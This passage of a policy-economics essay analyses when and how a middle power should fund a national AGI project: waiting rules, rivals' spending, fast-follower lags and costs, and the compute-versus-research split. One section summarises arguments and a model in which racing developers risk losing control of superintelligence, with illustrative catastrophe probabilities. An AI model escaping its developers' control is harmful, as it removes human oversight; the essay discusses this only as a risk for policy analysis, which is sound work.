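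US investment data fit this distinction, though they don't prove it. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly (2026) compared investment since 1950 with the business cycle, because uncertainty tends to rise in recessions. The correlation was 0.73 for equipment and buildings but 0.45 for research and development. They suggest that uncertainty discourages firms from building while giving them a reason to keep experimenting. Other economists attribute the steadiness of research spending to adjustment costs.

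A national AGI project faces both kinds of uncertainty. Chip prices and published training methods change regardless of what the government does, which favours waiting. But somebody has to train large models to find out how much compute AGI needs, whether a method that works in small runs will work in a very large one, and whether the project's own engineers can keep a new cluster running.

A project at the frontier has to pay for its own experiments to find out how much compute a capability takes. Its uncertainty is technical, which gives it a reason to start. A project well behind the frontier can learn from the results that leading companies disclose, since those companies run the experiments anyway. For that project, the compute requirement is more like a price that changes by itself. It still has to find out the limits of its own engineers, because a rival's success doesn't reveal them.

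### Spending in stages

Suppose a capability is worth $300 billion. A government can spend $10 billion on large experiments to learn whether the final run will cost $100 billion or $600 billion, which are equally likely. Committing to the whole project in advance has an expected cost of $360 billion, more than the capability is worth. But if the government continues only when the run costs $100 billion, it has a 50% chance of gaining $200 billion, so its expected gain is $90 billion after subtracting the cost of the experiments.

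If another developer will reveal the answer within a year at no charge, waiting is worth about $96 billion, so the government should wait. Even if costs don't fall, waiting is better as long as the answer arrives within about two and a half years. If the answer would take longer, the government does better to pay for its own experiments.

Pindyck credits Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman with showing, in 1981, that the early stages of a project can be worth funding even when the whole project has a negative expected value. Weitzman and two colleagues then used their model to assess demonstration plants for synthetic fuel, and found that learning about costs could justify the plants.

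*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy a full system now, run a pilot, or wait a period to see how far AI has advanced. A deployed system benefits from only a fraction of later improvements, while a pilot earns nothing but makes the company better at using later AI systems. A pilot is better than waiting when it costs less than the value it is expected to add to the later decision.

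In one of Tewari's numerical cases, a company expects AI to be 1.8 times as capable in the next period. If a deployed system captures a fifth of that improvement, full deployment loses 0.098 in the model's units, waiting gains 0.014 and a pilot gains 0.117. If it captures four-fifths, full deployment gains 0.358 and is the best choice. Faster progress can therefore lead a company to delay full deployment but spend more on pilots. Tewari chose the numbers for illustration, represents competitors only as a fixed cost of delay, and works for a firm that invests in AI, so the model supports the reasoning better than it supports any particular amount.

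For a national project, the same reasoning supports paying for buildings and power before chips. It also supports hiring staff and running experiments early, if what they learn will still be useful when methods change.

When a cluster takes years to build, algorithms keep improving during construction, so a government can order sooner. Suppose three years pass between paying for a cluster and using it, algorithms improve 3× a year, and the capability the government wants is again worth exactly what it would cost today. The government should order after only about two months, and buy a cluster about 3 per cent as large as today's methods would require. Most of the waiting then happens after the order.

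That is riskier than ordinary waiting because the government has to choose the cluster's size before it sees how much algorithms improve. If they improve only 2× a year, the cluster will be less than a third of the required size.

Waiting and then buying everything at once is also expensive. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, it takes one to four years to turn money into working compute, and faster spending wastes more of it. In an example from its documentation with a one-year timescale, an investor who spends as much in a year as the existing stock is worth loses about 70 per cent of the money. The r ÷ (r + g) rule leaves out this loss, so a government that follows it should spread the purchase over a longer period.

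When the project expands, each review should assess the value of the next unit rather than that of the whole programme. *AI for AI* (2026) models a power company that adds generating capacity for data centres in steps. Each new unit reduces what the existing ones earn, so the company may own very valuable plants and still have no reason to build another. Similarly, an AGI project may have a valuable cluster but gain little from adding chips, perhaps because the current method has stopped improving with scale.

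### Uncertain value, slower progress and lost chances

The waiting rule assumes that the capability's value is known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes private investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in AI as a bet on uncertain returns, partly because many companies are struggling to adopt the technology. A government that waits will learn from commercial sales how useful AI is in offices and factories, without paying to find out. It will learn much less from them about AI's value in intelligence work or defence, where it would have to try the systems itself.

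Bad news about value may also slow the fall in cost. According to the same report, companies may cut their spending sharply if revenue disappoints. Further gains would then depend more on algorithms, but the retraining experiments and model comparisons showed that some algorithmic progress depends on that spending too. A government that had planned on 3× a year might then get closer to the 1.57× from published methods, and its three-year wait would grow to more than five years.

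The cost could also stop falling. *Simulations* (2012), which gives scientists much the same advice as Gottbrath's group, adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If g drops to zero, r ÷ (r + g) equals one, and the government should buy immediately if the cost is below the value. The stop is hard to recognise because algorithms may improve little for a year and then jump, as they did when reasoning models arrived. A government that reviews the rate once a year may therefore mistake a pause for the end of progress, or expect progress to resume after it has ended.

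Finally, the rule assumes that the chance to invest will still be there. A government might lose it if export controls cut off its supply of chips, a new parliament cancels the programme, or a rival's success makes coming second worthless. McDonald and Siegel showed that a constant risk of the project's value dropping to zero has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so the government can add that risk to r.

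If a capability is worth exactly its cost today and that cost falls 3× a year, a government with no risk of losing the opportunity should wait three years, until the cost is 3.5 per cent of the value. A 10 per cent chance each year of losing the opportunity shortens the wait to two years and raises the buying point to 12 per cent of the value. A 50 per cent chance shortens the wait to ten months and raises the buying point to 40 per cent. Even then, the government should not buy on the first day, because it would gain nothing at today's price.

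## What does waiting cost when rivals keep spending?

A government with no rivals should wait about three years for a capability that is worth exactly what it costs today. If it has rivals, waiting that long may leave it far behind. The case against waiting depends on the assumptions that the prize goes to whoever arrives first or by a certain date, that rivals will keep spending while the government holds back, and that rivals also benefit from better algorithms and cheaper chips. If any of these assumptions is false, waiting looks much better.

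Leicht bases the proposal for a $500 billion middle-power laboratory on the assumption about the prize. He also notes that companies near the frontier see little business in being second best. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, now rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", but thinks other countries are in a different race.

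In a June 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht explained how a lead of a few months could grow. The country with the better AI could patent inventions first, build and test products sooner, and use the results to improve the next round. Leicht conceded that a few months matter little as long as new products take two years to leave the factory. The value of being first therefore depends partly on how quickly the rest of the economy can use what AI discovers.

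### Copying the old model and matching the new one

Suppose the leading developer spends $1 billion on a training run today. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.3×, the cost of repeating that run falls 3.9× a year, to about $66 million after two years. If algorithms instead improve 20× a year, the catch-up rate Scher expects, and hardware still improves 1.3×, repeating the run after two years would cost about $1.5 million.

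If the leader's spending grows 2.5× a year, its training run in two years will cost $6.25 billion. Matching that run will cost the same, which is 95 times the cost of reproducing the old model by then.

Spending at two leading companies has recently grown even faster. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) estimates OpenAI's growth at 3× a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Growth was slower in an earlier period. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of the largest final training runs grew about 1.6× a year from 2015 to 2022.

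| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying today's $1 billion model | $256 million | $66 million | $17 million |
| Parity if the leader's spending grows 1.6× a year | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Parity at 2.5× | $2.5 billion | $6.25 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Parity at 3× (OpenAI's rate) | $3 billion | $9 billion | $27 billion |
| Parity at 4× (Anthropic's rate) | $4 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion |

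The two company rates cover all computing, including computing used to serve customers, so a project with few customers would not have to match all of it. The rates also partly reflect higher prices. Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter included $5 billion of short-term deals, which cost far more than computing bought under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A government that started late and in a hurry would probably pay similar prices.

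The leading laboratories cannot keep tripling their spending every year. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity growth would slow to about 2.5× a year. The largest cloud companies' capital spending is growing even more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. The laboratories can outgrow the companies that build their data centres only by taking a larger share of those companies' spending, which they cannot do indefinitely.

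A lack of money is unlikely to stop rivals soon, though. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US infrastructure. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders had provided before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

A government that spends a steady sum also falls behind. If it spends $1 billion on a new run every year while the leader's spending grows by a factor of s, its lag grows each year by

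ln(s) ÷ (ln(s) + ln(a × h)) years

where a and h are again the yearly algorithmic and hardware gains. At 2.5×, the lag grows by about five months every year. At 4× it grows by six months, and at 1.6× by three. The government's models keep improving, but the leader's improve faster.

### How the same efficiency gain helps both sides

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better algorithms and chips. The access effect lowers the cost of a given performance, and the performance effect raises the performance that a given sum buys. They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized one and an individual who all want the same capability. Suppose that capability costs $2 billion today and gets 3.9× cheaper each year. A developer with a budget of $1 billion reaches it in six months, one with $100 million in a little over two years, and a research group with $1 million in about five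 and a half years. When the $100 million developer reaches it, the $1 billion developer can still train with ten times as much effective compute. If the larger developer also raises its budget, as leading companies have done, the gap widens.

Pilz and colleagues expect followers to close the gap when a task has a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Even then, leaders may keep their customers, for example by building their models into products that people already use. But in zero-sum contests such as high-speed trading or litigation, a small advantage can win most of the reward. Cyber-defence is probably closer to litigation than to reading digits, at least while attackers keep getting better models.

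In practice, leading companies also gain more than outsiders because they attract the best researchers, keep many methods secret, and in some cases design their own chips. An outsider whose only gain is the 1.57× a year from published methods would pay about $23 billion to match the leader's $6.25 billion run after two years, so waiting is worse for it than the table suggests.

Cheaper training may also push up the leader's spending, a pattern that Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls a Jevons paradox. If the fall in price explains all of the leader's spending growth, a 3.9× fall in the price of effective compute each year raises spending 2.5× and the amount bought 9.75×. The price elasticity of demand is then about 1.7, meaning that demand rises about 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price.

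If that elasticity held and algorithms improved 6× a year instead of 3×, the leader's spending would grow about 4× a year, and matching it after two years would cost $16 billion instead of $6.25 billion. This calculation overstates the effect, because rising revenue and investors' optimism also drive spending.

### Investing early to arrive before a rival

Economists have studied a very similar problem, in which firms decide when to buy a technology that keeps getting cheaper. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) considered two firms, either of which can take profits from the other by adopting first. A firm with no competitor would wait for the best combination of price and date. With a competitor, each firm does better by adopting slightly before the other's planned date, so the planned dates get earlier until being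 first is worth no more than being second. This preemption uses up the gain that the first firm would have made by waiting.

In the earlier example of a capability that is worth exactly its cost today, a lone government gains about 85 per cent of the value by waiting. If two governments compete and the second to buy gets nothing, one of them has to buy immediately at today's price, which leaves no gain.

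Now suppose the second government to arrive still gets half the value. One government buys after about six months, when the cost is 57 per cent of the full value. The other waits about three years and eight months and pays under 2 per cent. Each has a net gain of about 42 per cent of the full value, because the second government's lower cost makes up for the value it loses by arriving later.

Competition does not always speed up investment. Fudenberg and Tirole found that two firms may adopt a technology late and together if each would gain less by moving first than it would if both waited. Helen Weeds (2002) found a similar result for research in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*. In her model, two firms can invest in competing projects without knowing when they will succeed, and the first to succeed gets a patent whose value changes randomly over time.

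In some cases, one of two rival firms invests early to get ahead, and competition reduces the option value of waiting. In others, both wait longer than a single firm would, and longer than they would if they planned together, because each fears that investing will start a patent race. Since success takes time, a rival can respond to the first firm's investment before either has won.

Two governments might hold back for the same reason if each could see the other's project early and respond quickly. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a change in training methods inside one is much harder to see. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can hold back if racing is dangerous enough, but find this harder when they can hide their capabilities. A government is least likely to delay when it joins a race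 already under way, because holding back can no longer prevent the race.

### The waiting rule when value fades

The waiting rule can include competition without a full model of what rivals do. Suppose that the capability is worth V today and its value falls at a log rate of δ a year as rivals move ahead. With a cost of I today that falls at a rate of g, and a discount rate of r, the net gain from buying in year t is

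(V × e^(−δt) − I × e^(−gt)) × e^(−rt)

The government should buy when

cost ÷ remaining value = (r + δ) ÷ (r + g)

If V equals I, this happens after

t = ln((r + g) ÷ (r + δ)) ÷ (g − δ)

Suppose the discount rate is r = 0.04, the cost of building AGI falls threefold each year (g = 1.10), and rivals' spending reduces the value of building it at a rate of δ = 0.5 per year. The ratio (r + δ)/(r + g) is then 0.47, and the best wait is about 1.25 years, down from three years when rivals have no effect (δ = 0).

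| Decay rate δ | Value lost in a year | Best wait if value equals today's cost | Gain, as a share of today's value | Buy at once if value is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3.0 years | 85% | 28 times the cost |
| 0.25 | 22% | 1.6 years | 47% | 3.9 times the cost |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.25 years | 27% | 2.1 times the cost |
| 1.0 | 63% | 11 months | 3% | 1.1 times the cost |

As value fades faster, the wait shortens and the gain from it almost disappears. If value fell faster than cost, a government that values the capability at only today's price would lose money by buying later, so it should not buy at all. A government that believes AGI is worth several times its cost should start at once if the decay rate is 0.5 or higher. Competition also makes a doubtful purchase worse, so anyone who argues for a fast start because rivals are moving has to show that the capability is worth clearly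 more than its price today.

The decay rate is a guess, and it is probably much higher for cyber-defence than for reading medical scans.

### Leicht's $100 billion for every six months

Leicht gave the most specific published figure for the cost of delay in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that the project would need $500 billion if it started immediately and at least $100 billion more if it started in six months. Leicht added that the price would be "like $1 trillion" by the time governments had agreed to $600 billion.

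Leicht did not calculate these sums. *The Moonshot* does not estimate the cost of delay, and in the interview Leicht gave three reasons for the increase. If the project starts later, other buyers will have taken more of the available chips. American laboratories will be further ahead and less willing to sell access to their coding agents, which the project needs at first. The US government will also understand the project's importance better and be more likely to retaliate. Leicht did not quantify any of these effects, so the $100 billion is best read as an informed guess about how quickly the difficulty grows.

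Leicht's budget has $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres, and most of the other items, such as staff and political payments, would not grow automatically with rivals' spending. The guess of an extra $100 billion in six months therefore implies that the computing part grows about 35 per cent in that time, or 1.8× a year, which is slower than the growth of spending at Anthropic or OpenAI. At 2.5× a year the six-month increase would be about $167 billion, and at 4× it would be nearly $290 billion. However, Leicht based the budget on the computing that one American laboratory had already scheduled for the coming years, so it includes some of that growth.

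The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated a different cost of delay. In its financial model, a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, Leicht's 5 to 6 gigawatts would lose $25 billion to $30 billion for each year of delay, whereas Leicht's guess implies $200 billion a year. Most of Leicht's figure therefore comes from the rising price of parity, which depends on what others do, rather than from getting useful machines later.

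If the guess is right and a parliament takes six months to approve a project, ministers who ask for today's price will have to request more money before it starts. They would do better to ask for the price on the expected starting date and publish the assumptions behind it.

### The prize may not go to the first

Several writers doubt that the gains from AI depend at all on who is ahead. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that most organisations gain little from replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one, and more from redesigning the work, getting hold of private data and overcoming internal resistance. The argument fits most public services, but the article accepts that software development is an exception, and AI research is largely software development.

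*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that middle powers compete over how well they adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that follows this advice should use the fixed-capability cost and a small δ in its waiting rule. It still needs access to good models, which was the problem when the US government shut down Fable 5.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests that middle powers first pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips, and bargain for access to American models. If bargaining fails, the coalition could build its own models. This plan keeps that option open at low cost before the coalition commits $500 billion.

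Leicht estimates that a year of bargaining would raise the cost of the project from $500 billion to about $700 billion. If bargaining costs nothing else and success makes the project unnecessary, trying it first has a lower expected cost when the chance of success is above 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent. The evidence on that chance is mixed. ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has given Europe almost no leverage, as the blogger admits. The United States could put pressure on the Netherlands through security, finance and trade. A coalition might resist better, but its members could make separate deals, a risk that Leicht's project shares.

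### Racing can make the prize worth less

Racing to build superintelligence may also make it less valuable to the government that wins. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that expects to lose has a reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. Hurrying to build such a powerful technology also raises the risk that its developers lose control of it. And a government that succeeds would have enough power to threaten its own country's democracy.

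On one view, the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, which affects the case for preemption. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it fears that the other will, so better monitoring can change the outcome. This argument depends on both governments taking the dangers seriously. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely and sabotage can be prevented may still prefer to race.

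Gan models the control risk with three laboratories that each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys everything that all three have at stake. Laboratories that race take 18 months to go from AI that automates most coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen in their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because the 75 per cent is an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The comparison also leaves out consumers, who would wait longer for the benefits.

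When one laboratory alone adopts a slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Adding a laboratory raises the total risk in Gan's calibrated cases. A new national project that competes with existing companies would therefore add to the risk, while one that merged them, as Berg and Ho's definition of a national project requires, might reduce it at home. The merger would not restrain a competitor abroad and might prompt it to speed up.

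### What an agreed pause would save

An agreement between rivals would bring back some of the value of waiting, but how much depends on what the agreement limits. If everyone froze spending on frontier runs at $1 billion, algorithms and chips would keep improving, and so would the best models. After a two-year wait, the cost of parity would still be $1 billion instead of rising to $6.25 billion.

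If everyone agreed not to build more capable models, reaching parity with rivals would cost the same as copying an existing model. The $1 billion run would cost $66 million after two years, or about $240 million if the pause slowed algorithmic progress to 1.57× a year. The government would also have time to learn what the capability is worth before paying for it.

But the same savings would make the agreement easier to break. A run with ten times the effective compute of the permitted model would cost $10 billion at the start and about $660 million two years later. More companies and governments could afford to cheat, and they would need a smaller cluster, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. The United States has also invested more in frontier AI than China, which could use a pause to catch up in chipmaking, so the two governments would not value the agreement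 equally.

Existing commitments do not limit speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but lets each company set its own pace of development. In Gan's model, the accord lowers risk only through safety effort, and each company gains as much from speeding up as before.

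## Can a country follow cheaply behind the frontier?

A government that cannot afford to match the leaders, and does not want to wait, can pay every year for a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. The French company Mistral and several Chinese laboratories have worked this way, with varying success. Copying advances is cheaper than making them first, and the country always has a fairly recent model of its own.

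### Measuring the lag

Followers often release open-weight models, so outsiders can test them. Analysts usually measure the lag by counting the months between the release of a follower's best model and that of the leaders' model it matches. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

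Models that need a data centre are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models for every day from January to late May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI (2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). *Kimi K3*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, estimates the gap for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results.

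| Source, 2026 | Follower | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | General | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Interconnects, July | Kimi K3 | General | 3 to 5 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

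The two figures in the table's first row come from the same data. Epoch AI reran its analysis many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the runs, which gives a lag of four months. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher central score.

A lag measured this way is the age of the model that the follower has matched, not the time the follower will need to match today's best model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a model only 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. A lag can therefore look short just after the leaders make a jump that followers have yet to repeat. AISI saw such a jump in hacking skills in April 2026, with Anthropic's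 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat it.

The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of tests. V4 Pro is about two months behind the frontier by DeepSeek's own figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. On a mathematics contest, it scored 97 per cent against 100 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent against 78. Developers can't easily tune a model for PortBench because the test is private.

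The answer can vary widely by task, even for a single model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

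Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so followers are probably further behind than any of these figures suggest.

### What following costs

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the chips for a 100-day run would cost about $97 million, or roughly $7 million if the developer spread their price over four years of use. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V4 Pro therefore used 6.8 times less compute, a reduction equivalent to about 15× a year and close to the catch-up rate that Scher expects. However, the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and this is only one pair of models.

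The final training run is a small part of a follower's bill. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can copy a good deal from the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. At its recent growth rate of 4× a year, Anthropic would have spent about $7 billion, which would put the two Chinese companies' combined spending at less than $700 million. Followers also pay for staff and data, although junior researchers earn less at DeepSeek ($100,000 to $200,000 a year) than at OpenAI or Anthropic (about $350,000).

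Serving a model to users takes additional chips. DeepSeek admits it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing K3. A government that pays only for training could end up with a good model that most of its hospitals and ministries can't use.

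Nor does a constant lag mean a constant budget. Suppose the leader's spending on a training run grows by a factor of s each year, while the cost of reproducing an existing model falls by a factor of c. A follower L years behind then pays

1 ÷ (s × c)^L

of what the leader is spending at the time. The table applies this to a leader that spends $1 billion on its current run, with s = 2.5 and hardware improving 1.3× a year.

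| Lag | Follower's run if algorithms gain 3× a year | Follower's run at the 20× catch-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $470 million | $250 million |
| 6 months | $320 million | $125 million |
| 12 months | $105 million | $15 million |

The follower always pays the same fraction of the leader's costs, so its bill also grows 2.5× a year. A six-month follower that pays $125 million now would pay about $780 million in two years. That is still far less than matching the leader would cost, but few governments plan for a research budget that grows sixfold in two years. Commercial revenue may not cover the growth either. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, which is slower than 2.5×, and it reached only $105 million in 2025.

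### Leicht's case against following

Leicht argues that a fast follower is useless in the situation that would justify paying for one, when the US government restricts foreign access to the best American models. The follower could then no longer distil those models or even find out what they can do. As long as American companies keep selling them abroad, a country can import them and doesn't need a weaker model of its own.

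Leicht adds that the leaders' private coding agents will widen the gap. If Anthropic's own agents are much better than any outsiders can buy, its research will speed up more than its followers'. Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

How much a closed frontier would hurt followers depends on how much they rely on copying. Ho thinks distillation is the most useful of their methods, and guesses that it makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute but not a tenfold one. Without any copying, a follower's costs would move from the right-hand column of the table towards the middle one, so staying six months behind would cost about two and a half times as much. Interconnects, by contrast, judges from K3's quality that distillation played at most a small part in it. It credits Moonshot's own engineering, including design and data changes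 that the company says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous generation. American laboratories and the White House accuse Chinese developers of distilling on a large scale, but nobody outside Moonshot can determine how much K3 relied on it.

The claim about coding agents is a forecast, and the measured lags do not yet support it. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose only from three months to four. Ho described the leaders' gains from their own AI in April 2026 as noticeable at most, but expected them to matter much more within a few years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening.

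Leicht also thinks that followers distort policy. A minister who has put a few hundred million into a national champion has reason to believe its progress reports, and may put off negotiating for access to foreign models until it is too late. Governments also tend to protect such companies by making their own staff use them. Leicht says French civil servants, for example, spend the first five minutes of each meeting on a domestic video service that doesn't work, then switch to the phone.

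### What the Fable 5 shutdown showed

The essay's main evidence for a closed frontier is the June 2026 export-control order that interrupted access to Fable 5. The US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, and Leicht believes it gave no serious thought to the effect on allies. Leicht wrote the essay within days of the order, before the government lifted it.

The order left Anthropic's older Opus models on sale. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model that month, scored 42 per cent on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. A European follower model as good as GLM-5.2 would therefore have been little use during the shutdown, because customers could still buy a better one from Anthropic.

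The episode supports Leicht's view that a follower would not have replaced Fable 5. It is weaker evidence for spending $500 billion on parity, because the loss was partial and temporary. A follower would be worth much more if an order covered every American model, or if a partial order lasted for years while the leading models kept improving.

### The follower as a fallback

Leicht's choice between open and closed access leaves out the case where access is usually good but might fail. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* covers that case and takes a more favorable view of following. It recommends long-term government agreements to import frontier AI and distinguishes three risks that such agreements have to cover.

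Suppliers may raise prices or sell a weaker version, which a country can guard against by keeping its software able to switch between models. They may also ration computing when it is scarce. Since nobody can stockpile AI, a country can protect itself by buying from several providers and building some data centres at home. Only the risk of a complete cut-off calls for a follower. Leicht suggests secure national infrastructure for the most sensitive work, with a company such as Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies. Governments should give this fallback limited support that does not come at the expense of imports, and stop if it becomes a drain on money.

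A government can already download an open-weight model and keep it as a cheaper fallback. AISI notes that the developer can't alter or withdraw it afterwards, and that the user's data stays on site. It can also be cheaper to run: on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. But the downloaded model falls behind newer ones, and Leicht doubts that Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models once other countries depend on them. President Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech in July 2026, which is some reassurance but isn't binding.

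A domestic follower would also keep a team in practice, so a government that later decided to race would not start from nothing. This benefit is harder to value. Moonshot is the best example of such a team. It went from a follower's budget to near the top of several rankings. Leicht's budget includes buying out roughly half of the middle powers' AI companies, which implies that their staff and data are worth something. But Leicht would not build the project around these companies, because they have not come close to the frontier and the best researchers would not want to join them.

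### What six or twelve months would mean

In December 2026, a country six months behind would have a model about as good as Fable 5, and a country twelve months behind would have the equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

A model twelve months behind the frontier is probably good enough for most public services, such as answering questions about benefits, translating documents or summarising medical records. On tests of scientific knowledge and school mathematics, the best followers already score within a few points of the leaders, and there is little room left for scores to rise. A twelve-month lag is probably also acceptable for confidential work that a ministry would not send to a foreign company, because the realistic alternative may be no AI at all.

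Hacking is different. A model twelve months behind would predate the jump of April 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a November 2025 model in AISI's simulated attack, completing about 11 of the 32 steps. A model six months behind would put defenders roughly level with criminals, who can download the same open-weight models. Those models are already dangerous. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders who can use the leaders' closed models have several months to repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them. A six-month follower can't provide that head start. The follower's country would also be behind a hostile state with its own frontier model.

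Any lag defeats a project whose purpose is to build AGI first. For aims that a lag harms but does not defeat, the decay rate δ from the waiting rule gives a rough measure of the loss. If a capability loses value at δ = 0.5 a year, a country keeps 78 per cent of the value if it gets the capability six months late, and 61 per cent if it gets it a year late. At the catch-up rate, the six-month follower's training run costs an eighth of the leader's. Even with experiments and staff added, following six months behind looks like good value, unless the leader can use those six months to prevent others from catching up.

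## How should a budget be split between compute and algorithmic research?

Leading AI developers and the followers that copy them both spend more on experiments than on final training runs. A government that builds its own models therefore has to divide its money between chips for the final run and research into better methods, both of which raise effective compute. A short calculation gives a starting point for the split, although most of its assumptions don't hold in real projects.

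### The split rule

Suppose a project has a budget of B dollars. It spends C on chips for the final run and R on research, so C + R = B. If algorithmic efficiency rises with research spending to the power γ, then

effective compute = k × C × R^γ

where k is a constant that covers the price of chips and the state of the field at the start. If γ is 0.5, efficiency rises by about half a per cent when research spending rises by 1 per cent.

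The logarithm of effective compute is ln k + ln C + γ × ln R. Moving a dollar from chips to research lowers this sum by 1/C and raises it by γ/R. The split is best when the loss equals the gain, which happens when R = γ × C. Research then takes

R ÷ B = γ ÷ (1 + γ)

of the budget. That is a third if γ = 0.5, half if γ = 1 and two-thirds if γ = 2.

Cheaper chips do not change the split, because they only raise k. The size of the budget does not change it either, but effective compute grows as B^(1+γ). If γ = 1, doubling the budget doubles both the number of chips and the efficiency of the methods, so effective compute quadruples. Two countries that each spend $50 billion and do not share their methods would then each get a quarter of the effective compute of a joint $100 billion project.

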